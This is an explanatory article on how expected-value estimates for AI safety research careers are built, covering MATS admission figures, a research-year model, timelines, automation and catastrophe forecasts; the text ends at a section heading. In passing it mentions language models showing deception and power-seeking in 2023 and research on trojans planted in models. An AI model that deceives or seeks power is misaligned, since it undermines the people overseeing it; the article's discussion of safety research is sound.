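# Expected-value estimates for careers in AI safety research: how the steps are multiplied and what they assume

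## What a chained career estimate is and where the method came from

An expected-value estimate for a career in AI safety research is an attempt to put a number on the good that one more person would do by taking up that work. AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems behave as people intend and to limit the damage when they don't. Most people who make these estimates come from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. Many of them worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over the future. If that worry is sound, even a tiny contribution to preventing such an outcome could be worth more than a lifetime of good work elsewhere, and they use the estimate to check whether it would be.

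For a career in AI safety research to lower the risk, a person has to get into the field, then do useful research, and the research has to lower the risk. A chained estimate gives each of these steps a number and multiplies the numbers together. Choosing these numbers is much harder than multiplying them, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or measured how much research it takes to prevent one.

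### The basic terms

Expected value is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*, an explainer from a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, uses the example of a disaster rescue. An effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of 10 lives, and so does one with a 20% chance of saving 50. The first effort saves either 100 people or, nine times out of ten, nobody. An effort can therefore have a high expected value and still be likely to achieve nothing, which is the normal case in AI safety.

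Each probability in a chained estimate must be conditional, meaning that it is the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have happened. For example, if 1 in 5 applicants become researchers and half of those researchers produce something useful, then 1 in 10 applicants produce something useful. The one-half figure must describe only people who became researchers. If it described all applicants, it would already include the difficulty of getting hired, and multiplying it by 1 in 5 would count that difficulty twice.

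An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* illustrates this by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The death tolls differ by about 1%, but only the second war is existential, because it destroys everything that later generations would have had. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people use the term in different ways, and the differences affect the arithmetic. A forecast of human extinction should be lower than a forecast of existential catastrophe, because it leaves out futures in which people survive under a permanent and terrible regime. Anyone using a published probability therefore has to check which of the two it describes.

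One person's effect on such a risk is tiny, so people who work on these estimates have a unit for it, the microdoom. One microdoom is an absolute change of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. Averting one would lower a risk of 10% to 9.9999%, or a risk of 50% to 49.9999%.

### The formula and a toy case

In its general form the estimate is a product of five factors:

*expected value of the career = chance of entering the field × useful research years × risk reduction per year × counterfactual share × value of averting the catastrophe*

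The counterfactual share is the part of a person's contribution that would not have happened if they had chosen differently. If an equally good candidate would have taken the same job and done the same work, the share is close to zero, even if the work is important.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a student has a 1 in 5 chance of becoming a safety researcher. A student who does would work ten useful years, each lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, for a career total of 1 in 100,000. Half of that reduction would have happened without the student. The expected reduction is therefore 0.2 × 1/100,000 × 0.5, or one in a million, which is called one microdoom. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, averting one microdoom would save about 8,000 lives in expectation.

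The figure of 8,000 lives is a one-in-a-million chance multiplied by 8 billion people. The student will almost certainly not save anyone. The figure also leaves out people not yet born, whom many effective altruists would count and who would raise it enormously. Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the result. Working out the odds of being hired more carefully doesn't correct a mistake about the risk reduction per year.

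### Two ways to fill in the formula

One design builds up from a person's own steps. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* presents models of this type, made for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They cover a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university student group and research stipends. They measure the benefit in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of research weighted by factors such as the researcher's role and ability. This works well for the early steps, where application numbers and hiring records are available. Converting research years to microdooms also requires an estimate of how much a year of research reduces risk.

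The other design estimates the effect of the whole field and divides it by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers lower the risk by one percentage point, the average researcher lowers it by 1 in 100,000, which is the figure in the toy case. The estimator doesn't have to trace how one person's papers might change the behaviour of some future AI system, but does have to guess what the entire field achieves. Another complication is that one more researcher usually adds less than the average.

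In practice, people combine the two approaches. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* (2015) introduced a calculator for estimating the chance that joining the field averts a catastrophe. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), written by a first-year university student, combines a share of the field's effect with a chain of personal steps.

### Early estimates for careers in politics

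Both designs appear in work that 80,000 Hours published on British politics, where the data are far better. In February 2012 Carl Shulman, then director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, wrote a blog post titled *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* He estimated that a Briton picked at random had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of ever being a member of parliament (MP). The chance was about 1 in 500 for an Oxford graduate, and perhaps 1 in 125 for a graduate of Oxford's course in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE), which is popular with future politicians.

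Most of these graduates never run for office, though, so the figures understate the chances of someone who tries. To estimate those chances, Shulman looked up the careers of 22 former presidents of Oxford's student union and its main debating society. Ten had gone into politics, and four of the ten had become MPs. Shulman assumed that half of those he couldn't trace had tried and failed, and settled on a chance of perhaps 1 in 3. That is about four successes in twelve attempts, so two fewer successes would have halved the estimate.

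Shulman thought the chance of becoming Prime Minister might be as high as 1 in 100 for a former student president who was already an MP. Multiplying this by the 1/3 chance that a student president becomes an MP gives 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300, the top of his range for a student president still at Oxford (the bottom was 1 in 500). The 1 in 100 is a conditional probability and would be far too high for students in general.

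Shulman stopped at the odds and left the value of holding office for another day. Paul Christiano (2014), in *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, went on to a sum of money. Christiano, who later became well known for research on AI alignment, wanted to know how much public spending an Oxford PPE graduate could expect to direct by setting out to become a politician. These are the factors:

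| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PPE graduates' share of the influence of MPs and ministers | 1/6 | Data: about 5% of MPs and 20–25% of the cabinet and shadow cabinet, plus a judgement on how to weigh the two |
| One able, committed graduate's share of that | 1/50 | Data on class size (about 200 UK students a year), plus conversations with students about how many want a political career |
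| MPs' and ministers' share of influence on policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
| Share of spending that policy determines | 1/2 | Judgement |
| UK public spending in 2013 | £720 billion | Data |
| Loss from having unusual aims | 1/4 to 1 | Judgement |
| Loss from having very specific aims | 1/5 to 1/2 | Judgement |

The first two factors multiply to 1/300 and the next two to 1/16, so the product is 1/300 × 1/16 × £720 billion = £150 million. The last two rows reduce this to between £7.5 million and £75 million. Although a politician can serve for decades, the estimate can use a single year's budget because Christiano also uses a single year's graduates. Over twenty years, twenty budgets would be shared among twenty graduating classes, so the amount per graduate would be the same.

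The summary at the top of the estimate describes the 1/8 and the 1/2 as informed by political science literature. Further down, however, Christiano says he found no credible work bearing directly on the 1/8 and relied on some political memoirs, the news and a textbook. The 1/8 comes from halving three times, once for the electorate, once for other players in party politics, and once for civil servants, regulators and the like. The four judgement rows reduce the estimate from £2.4 billion by a factor of between 32 and 320. The result therefore depends heavily on judgement, and Christiano puts the error at an order of magnitude or more. He also calls his inputs conservative but expects further inquiry to lower the estimate, and these two views are hard to reconcile.

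The estimate also depends heavily on whose career it is. For a randomly chosen student at Oxford or Cambridge, the same method gives under £2 million before the final discounts, 80 times less than for the committed PPE graduate.

### Why count influence as a share of a total?

The assumption that a politician's influence is a share of all political influence needs defending more than any other step. 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning about influence in politics* (2014) argues against marking that share down because politicians work under precedent, party discipline and pressure from colleagues. If each government can depart only slightly from the laws it inherits, precedent limits what the current government can do, but it also means that the laws this government passes will limit its successors. Across a wide range of models, the two effects roughly cancel. Party discipline works similarly, since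 a politician who has trouble breaking with the party line gains more from shifting it. So among 100 politicians with one vote each, each has about 1% of the total impact.

80,000 Hours lists several limits to this argument. Pressure from outside the group does not cancel out, because it moves influence from politicians to whoever is applying the pressure. A vote that needs a bare majority could in principle make one politician decisive and the rest irrelevant, although uncertainty about how others will vote spreads influence more evenly. The remaining influence is diffuse, and much of it works through precedents and opinions years later, which suits someone with broad aims but is not much use to someone with a particular project. Christiano applies his last two discounts for that reason.

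The method is harder to apply to AI safety. A guess at one person's share of the British budget starts from a published figure, but no one publishes the total amount by which safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the estimator has to guess that total as well as one person's share of it.

### The same product in problem rankings

80,000 Hours now relies on a related calculation to decide which problems to recommend. 80,000 Hours ranks global problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, and risks from advanced AI come first. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the three words quantitative definitions, which *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the scheme, helpfully writes out as ratios:

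- scale: the good that comes from each percentage point of the problem solved
- solvability: how many percentage points get solved for each 1% added to the resources
- neglectedness: the percentage by which one more person (or unit of money) raises those resources

When the three factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. Suppose that solving a problem completely would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, that doubling the effort would solve a tenth of it, and that 1,000 people already work on it. One more person would then cut the risk by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/1,000, which is 1 in 100,000, or ten microdooms. This matches the conversion table 80,000 Hours provides for its scores.

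This is another version of the design that divides the effect of a field. Solvability and neglectedness together represent the risk reduction that one person brings about, and scale represents what that reduction is worth. Neglectedness is included because returns usually diminish. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* treats returns as roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort yields about the same progress and a problem with ten times the resources is about ten times harder for a newcomer to move. The three factors leave out the chance of getting into the field and how good a particular person would be at the work. 80,000 Hours covers the second with a separate score for personal fit, noting that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

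80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on the absolute figures in that table and prefers to compare one problem with another. It also doesn't believe the 10,000-fold differences that the scores sometimes produce. It says that very little of its work involves explicit estimates of the impact of different careers.

People who want an explicit figure for AI safety research have to start with the chance of becoming a researcher and the number of useful years that follow. They then estimate how much the field lowers the risk and what share of that reduction is due to one person. Next, they allow for the chance that someone else would have done the work, and for research that does harm. Finally, they put a value on the catastrophe averted.

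## Estimating the chance of becoming a researcher and the useful years that follow

The first two factors in the formula are the chance of entering the field and the number of useful research years that follow. To enter, a person has to pursue the work seriously, complete a training programme or a PhD, find a research post, and stay in the field. Training programmes count their applicants, and some follow up their graduates, so there is better data on these steps than on anything later in the formula.

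The chance that someone seriously pursues the career is the exception, because application records leave out everyone who took an interest in AI safety and then drifted into another job. This matters less for someone deciding whether to try, because the step is largely under their control. They can set its probability to one to estimate what would happen if they tried. The organiser of a student group can't do that, since many members may never apply for anything.

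### Getting into a training programme

The most detailed recent figures come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
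| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Drew interest from a mentor (such as a work test or interview) | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

Multiplying the conditional probabilities in the last column gives the 5.7% at the bottom of the column beside it. The rate varies with the type of work. MATS made offers to 6.4% of the people who chose the empirical track, 5.2% of those who chose theory and 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy, though many people chose more than one track.

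The acceptance rate also varies with the number of applicants, so a base rate can go out of date within months. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for that summer (including a few duplicates), up from 1,296 for the cohort before. If the earlier applicants had competed for the same 126 offers, 9.7% of them would have received one.

### How far does the rate apply to one applicant?

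The 5.7% applies to an applicant picked at random, but applicants vary widely. MATS used a language model to grade applications and give each applicant a composite score for research skills, technical execution and soft skills. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the 1,683 applicants for the empirical track into fifths by score. Mentors ranked 0.9% of the lowest fifth and 28.7% of the top fifth. About 73% of the ranked applicants on this track received offers, so the chance of an offer was roughly 21% for someone in the top fifth and under 1% for someone in the lowest.

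Part of that gap exists because MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached the mentors. Among those who did, the score was less predictive of who was ranked. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random from this group, the ranked one would have the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Applicants don't know their score in advance, but they can estimate it roughly. Research skills make up half the score, and MATS lowers that half by up to 40% if a person's experience is far from the mentors' topics. A good software engineer with no research experience should therefore not assume the top-fifth rate.

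A strong application is also poor evidence that someone will do strong research. In MATS (2026), applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in the ratings that mentors later gave fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. So an applicant with good credentials can reasonably raise their estimate of their chance of getting in, but has much weaker grounds for raising their estimate of their expected output once they are in.

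People can also apply more than once. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 6.2% of first-time applicants and 15.2% of returning ones. If those rates applied to a typical applicant, two attempts would give a chance of 1 − (0.938 × 0.848), or about 20%, of making a ranked list at least once. That is probably too high for a typical rejected applicant, because those who reapply may be the ones who came close the first time or have improved since.

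### From a programme to a research post

MATS has 527 alumni and reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Multiplying that share by the offer rate gives a random applicant about a 4.6% chance of getting into MATS and then working in the field. For the top fifth on the empirical track, the same calculation gives about 17%.

The 80% is less reliable than the application figures, and an older survey shows how wrong such a number can be. In 2024 MATS asked the alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing, and 46% replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment research. The true share among all the alumni could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. A 2025 survey has a similar weakness because the 123 alumni who answered chose to do so, and MATS treats the results as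 an upper bound on its impact.

Not everyone in the 78% who were doing alignment research had a job in it. That figure consisted of 49% who were working or interning somewhere and 29% who were doing research independently. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found it too stressful to live on short-term grants.

Other programmes publish less. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that over 35% of past participants in its fellowship went on to work there full-time on AI safety, and that others took safety jobs elsewhere. MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for a further six months of funding, but that rate covers only people who got in, did well enough to want to continue, and applied. ARENA, a five-week course in machine learning skills for safety work, had 26 in-person participants in its May–June 2026 round, so one person's outcome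 changes that round's placement rate by almost four percentage points.

All of these figures cover only the early years of a career. The first MATS cohort took part in the winter of 2021–22, so its members finished the program less than five years ago. Any estimate that assumes ten or twenty useful years is extrapolating from those early years.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

A 2023 model for the Center for AI Safety puts all these steps into one formula. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses it to compare programmes, some of which have since closed, but the method also works for a single person. Its unit, the quality-adjusted research year, is a full year of work done today by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The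 expected number of such years per participant is:

*role weight × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying) dt*

The integral adds up the product in brackets over the next 60 years. Research time is zero until the person starts doing research. Relevance is the topic's value relative to adversarial robustness, so a topic worth ten times as much scores 10. Productivity is relative to the person's own peak, and the time discount lowers the value of later work. The last term is the chance that the person hasn't yet left AI research. Role and ability are outside the integral because the model holds them constant over time.

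A role weight is the number of hours of a research scientist's time that one hour of a person's time is worth. A research scientist has a weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or a PhD student 0.1. After a PhD, a participant's expected role weight is about 0.67, and a 5% chance of becoming a professor would account for 0.5 of that.

The post starts with a simple example in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who starts in two years and works for 58 years until retirement. Ability, relevance and productivity are all set to 1, nobody leaves, and there is no discount. Each student's expected output is therefore 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 quality-adjusted research years. Without the programme, it would have been zero, because the students would have worked on topics with no relevance to safety. The programme therefore produces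 an expected 11.6 quality-adjusted research years, or 58 per $1 million.

The real programmes need more realistic inputs. The table shows how the estimates change as the model takes in one group of factors after another, in quality-adjusted research years per $1 million:

| Factors included so far | Atlas Fellowship (high school students) | Undergraduate safety course | University student group | Undergraduate research stipends |
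|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| + chance of each role, and role weights | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| + ability and relevance of topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| + productivity, leaving the field, and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

For stipends, the last step cuts 18,000 to 340, a factor of 53, mostly because the model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay. Work done *t* years from now therefore has a weight of 0.8 to the power *t*. In the simple example, this reduces 58 years of research to the equivalent of 2.9 years done today, and each student's 1.16 years to less than 0.06. Low productivity early in a career and the chance of leaving account for the rest of the cut. The student group loses less because some of its members are already PhD students and will start sooner.

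With the 20% discount rate, the career of a researcher who starts today and never stops is worth at most 4.5 present-day years, and that of one who starts in eight years is worth at most 0.75. Someone who uses this rate therefore can't also count thirty years of research at full value.

Relevance affects the final figure as much as time does and is harder to estimate. According to the post, switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change that figure a thousandfold. The post also describes most of its inputs as first-pass guesses, many made after only a moment's thought.

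Readers objected most to the post's two baselines for comparison. The post estimates that funding a talented scientist for one year to study trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) yields 84 quality-adjusted research years for $500,000, and that funding a PhD student for five years yields 8.7 for $250,000. One reader couldn't see how a single year of work could count as 84. The scientist is assumed to have ten times average ability and to work on a topic with ten times the relevance, which multiplies the year by 100, and adjustments for discounting and productivity reduce this to 84. The PhD student starts from the same 100 but has a role weight of 0.1 and about half of peak productivity. Another reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found only ability values of one.

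Assuming ordinary ability instead would reduce the value of funding the scientist from 170 to about 17 quality-adjusted research years per $1 million, and stipends would look 20 times as good as funding a scientist directly, rather than twice as good. The choice also affects estimates for individuals. An estimator who starts with the risk reduction per year from an average safety researcher can't multiply it by 84 to value one year of a talented person's work, because the average safety researcher also works on relevant topics and would score well above 1 on this scale.

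### Why the chain should be a tree

A simple chain assigns zero value to everyone who drops out along the way, although many of them still do valuable work. The alumni in the 2024 MATS survey included people working on AI policy in government and founders of safety organisations such as Apollo Research and Timaeus. Some were considering grantmaking or helping to run programmes like MATS. A tree gives each of these paths its own branch, with a probability and a value.

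The following example uses invented numbers. A student applies to a training programme and has a 20% chance of getting in. Participants have a 60% chance of getting a research post. Of those who get one, 75% stay for eight useful years and the others leave after two. Participants who don't get a post do policy work or help run programmes, which counts as two research years. Of the rejected applicants, 20% get into research later by another route and do four useful years, and the rest go back to their old plans.

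| Outcome | Probability | Useful years | Probability × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme, post, stays | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.09 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Programme, post, leaves early | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Programme, then policy or support work | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Rejected, enters by another route | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Rejected, returns to old plans | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
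| Total | 1.00 | | 1.58 |

The chain counts only the first row, which gives 0.72 years. The tree gives more than twice as much, mostly because it includes people who entered the field by another route. Programme records capture this group poorly because programmes usually don't keep track of the people they reject.

A tree of career outcomes can also lower the estimate. Three alumni in the MATS survey were working on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. Someone who thinks such work increases the risk from AI should give that branch a negative value.

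### Is research worth more now or later?

At a discount rate of 20% a year, research done in eight years is worth 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of research done today. One year of research now is therefore worth about six years then, which lowers the estimate for a student who plans to start with a degree and a PhD.

The argument for such a high rate is that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, and one more person can shape the direction of a field of three far more than that of a field of 300. The Center for AI Safety post suggests that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, had begun a year earlier, the field might have had 20% more researchers. The post considers even 30% plausible, and notes that the rate would be higher still if advanced AI arrived earlier.

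The opposite view is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, which only later researchers will have. If each year of delay made research 20% *more* valuable, a year of research now would be worth only 0.23 of a year of research eight years from now. The two views differ by a factor of about 26. The post replies that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking in 2023, and that tests for dangerous capabilities should carry over to later systems. This is a good answer for some topics, but it is less convincing for the study of, say, agents that carry out research for days at a time, which nobody could have observed in 2023.

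A single rate also combines how crowded the field will be, how good its tools will be, and whether there will be any time left. Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, separates these in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), which compares work aimed at scenarios where human-level AI comes "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at scenarios where it comes "later" (20 to 70 years away). Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work then adds a benefit inversely proportional to that total. If AI comes soon, there will have been less time to work on the problem, so the total will be smaller and each extra unit will add more.

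In the first of his two models, the value of soon-focused work relative to later-focused work is the product of three ratios:

*(probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work done if later ÷ total work done if soon)*

Researchers at the institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so work aimed at the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely. The product depends heavily on the third ratio, for which estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30. That range alone moves the product from about 0.5 to 10.

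The model also assumes that today's work doesn't attract more people to the field. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date. The relevant figure is then the ratio of past work on the two problems, which has a median of 3. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, making later-focused work about 1.5 times as valuable as early-focused work. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. For an individual, this favours direct research for early scenarios and recruiting or teaching for late ones.

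### How many years of human research remain?

Cotton-Barratt counted anything within two decades as soon, but some forecasters now measure the remaining time in months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a student who starts a PhD now may finish after human research has stopped making much difference.

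Lifland and colleagues' biggest single piece of evidence is a November 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Most of their simple extrapolations from there give a date in the second half of 2027, one gives mid-2028, and a more detailed model gives a median as early as February 2027.

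There are good reasons not to plan a career around that date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. It also finds that most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Less than three months before the AI Futures Project's update, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the project now infers. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that timelines should get shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He advises against any plan whose success depends on whether the crucial events happen in 2027.

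A career estimate can follow that advice by using several end dates instead of one. The table below compares a person who can do research immediately with one who needs three years of training. Its probabilities are invented, and years are counted from the end of 2026. The last column is a guess at how much safety research the whole field will have done by each end date, compared with the 2027 scenario.

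| Human research stops mattering at the end of | Probability | Years left, ready now | Years left, after training | Total research by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2030 | 30% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2045 | 30% | 19 | 16 | 10 |

Weighted by probability, the person who is ready now has 7.3 years left and the student has 5.1, so training reduces the total by about 30%. The 2045 scenario accounts for 78% of the first figure and 94% of the second. Cotton-Barratt's argument implies, however, that a year counts for less in scenarios where the field does more research overall. Dividing each scenario's years by the figure in the last column gives 1.4 for the person who is ready now and 0.6 for the student, so by this measure training reduces the value by more than half. Training could still be worthwhile if it made the student much better at research, or if the student wouldn't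 get a post without it.

### Does automation shrink or multiply a researcher's output?

The years that remain may also be unusually productive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per day.

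Agents that succeed 46% of the time still leave a lot of work for people. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents at OpenAI fail more than one time in five once tasks are longer than about 16 minutes. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures because it requires a much higher success rate. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to a researcher who checks its results, but a company would need a far more reliable one to do without the researcher.

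People still contribute mainly ideas and judgement. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, although the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. When OpenAI's safety monitoring staff named ideas behind two recent models, they credited all of them to people. One OpenAI researcher, though, had no confidence that humans would keep this advantage for long.

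For now, OpenAI is adding human effort to safety research. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through new hires. This suggests that agents haven't yet replaced safety researchers, but it isn't clear evidence that agents make them more valuable, because much of the growth followed a security incident in July.

If agents do half of a researcher's work and take no time to supervise, the researcher's output doubles. If they do nine tenths, it rises tenfold, and two years at that rate would equal twenty ordinary years. If they do everything, the researcher adds nothing, so a researcher's contribution could peak shortly before it falls to zero.

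Simply multiplying the useful years by ten would overstate a new researcher's effect, because everyone else in the field gets the same tools. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each produce five times as much as before. One more researcher adds 5 units to a total of 5,000, which is the same 0.1% as when each produced one unit. If returns are logarithmic, the newcomer's effect on the risk is also unchanged. If AI companies then run agents that produce another 5,000 units without any extra researchers, the newcomer adds 5 units to 10,000, which halves their effect.

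Researchers also have unequal access to the tools. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, while Anthropic's fellows receive about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $500 a day. An independent researcher on a small grant may have much less. They could fall behind the average even while producing more than any researcher did a few years ago.

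## Estimating how much the field lowers the risk, and one person's share

To convert research years into microdooms, an estimator needs three more numbers: the probability of catastrophe, the fraction of that probability that extra research removes, and the amount of research everyone else will do. Forecasters have published many figures for the probability of catastrophe, and there are rough counts for the amount of research, but the fraction removed is mostly guesswork.

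### How likely is a catastrophe?

Published forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100. Much of this is real disagreement, but the forecasters also answered different questions.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
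| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

The 2022 forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which published its results in 2023. Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and specialists in various risks debated before giving their final answers. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years. The medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts, four to six times their medians for extinction.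 Extinction is a narrower category than existential catastrophe, while the 10% threshold also covers disasters from which humanity would recover.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about something closer to the right event. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published at top AI venues and gave different random groups different versions of the question. On the general version, shown in the table above, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. Another version covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. That risk is part of the general one, so it can't be more probable, yet 51% answered 10% or more. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this small difference raised the median from 5% to 10%.

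The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. The summit's organisers invited leaders and key thinkers on existential risk, and people rarely devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. The published results cover only the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. Those answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. The question also included causes other than AI, so these figures are upper limits for AI alone. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and noted that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad.

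A public audience can be even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked an audience at Harvard University almost the same question as Grace and colleagues' general version. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, although the slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed. The 2022 tournament had a milder self-selection problem, because 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

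The most recent expert figures in the table come from LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An estimator who assumed a short research career because they expect powerful AI soon should use the rapid scenario's figure of 10%.

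Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the general version of Grace and colleagues' question. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers. The models' agreement isn't much evidence about the risk, because they have probably learned from what people wrote, including earlier surveys. A newer survey of researchers would be more useful. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the team repeated it in 2024, but the results were not yet out in October 2025.

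### Choosing a figure

An expected value is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so someone who is unsure which forecaster to believe should average the forecasts, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Most summaries of these surveys give medians instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 22 forecasters with opposing views spent eight weeks on the subject. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A person who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should use about 10%, almost all of which comes from the concerned group's forecast.

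By the same logic, a person who trusts all of Grace and colleagues' respondents equally should use their mean of 16.2%, not their median of 5%. But a few careless high answers can raise the mean a lot.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on these forecasts at all. The objection has force for governments because they have to justify their policies to people who don't share the forecasters' assumptions. An individual can take it into account by running the calculation with several values, such as 0.4%, 5% and 25%, and checking whether the choice of career changes.

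The source of a figure is also worth checking. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* used a default of 0.75% and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member later pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, 33 times as high, and that even its most optimistic forecaster had given a figure above 0.75%. The student who wrote the estimate couldn't work out where the number had come from.

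### The 2015 calculator

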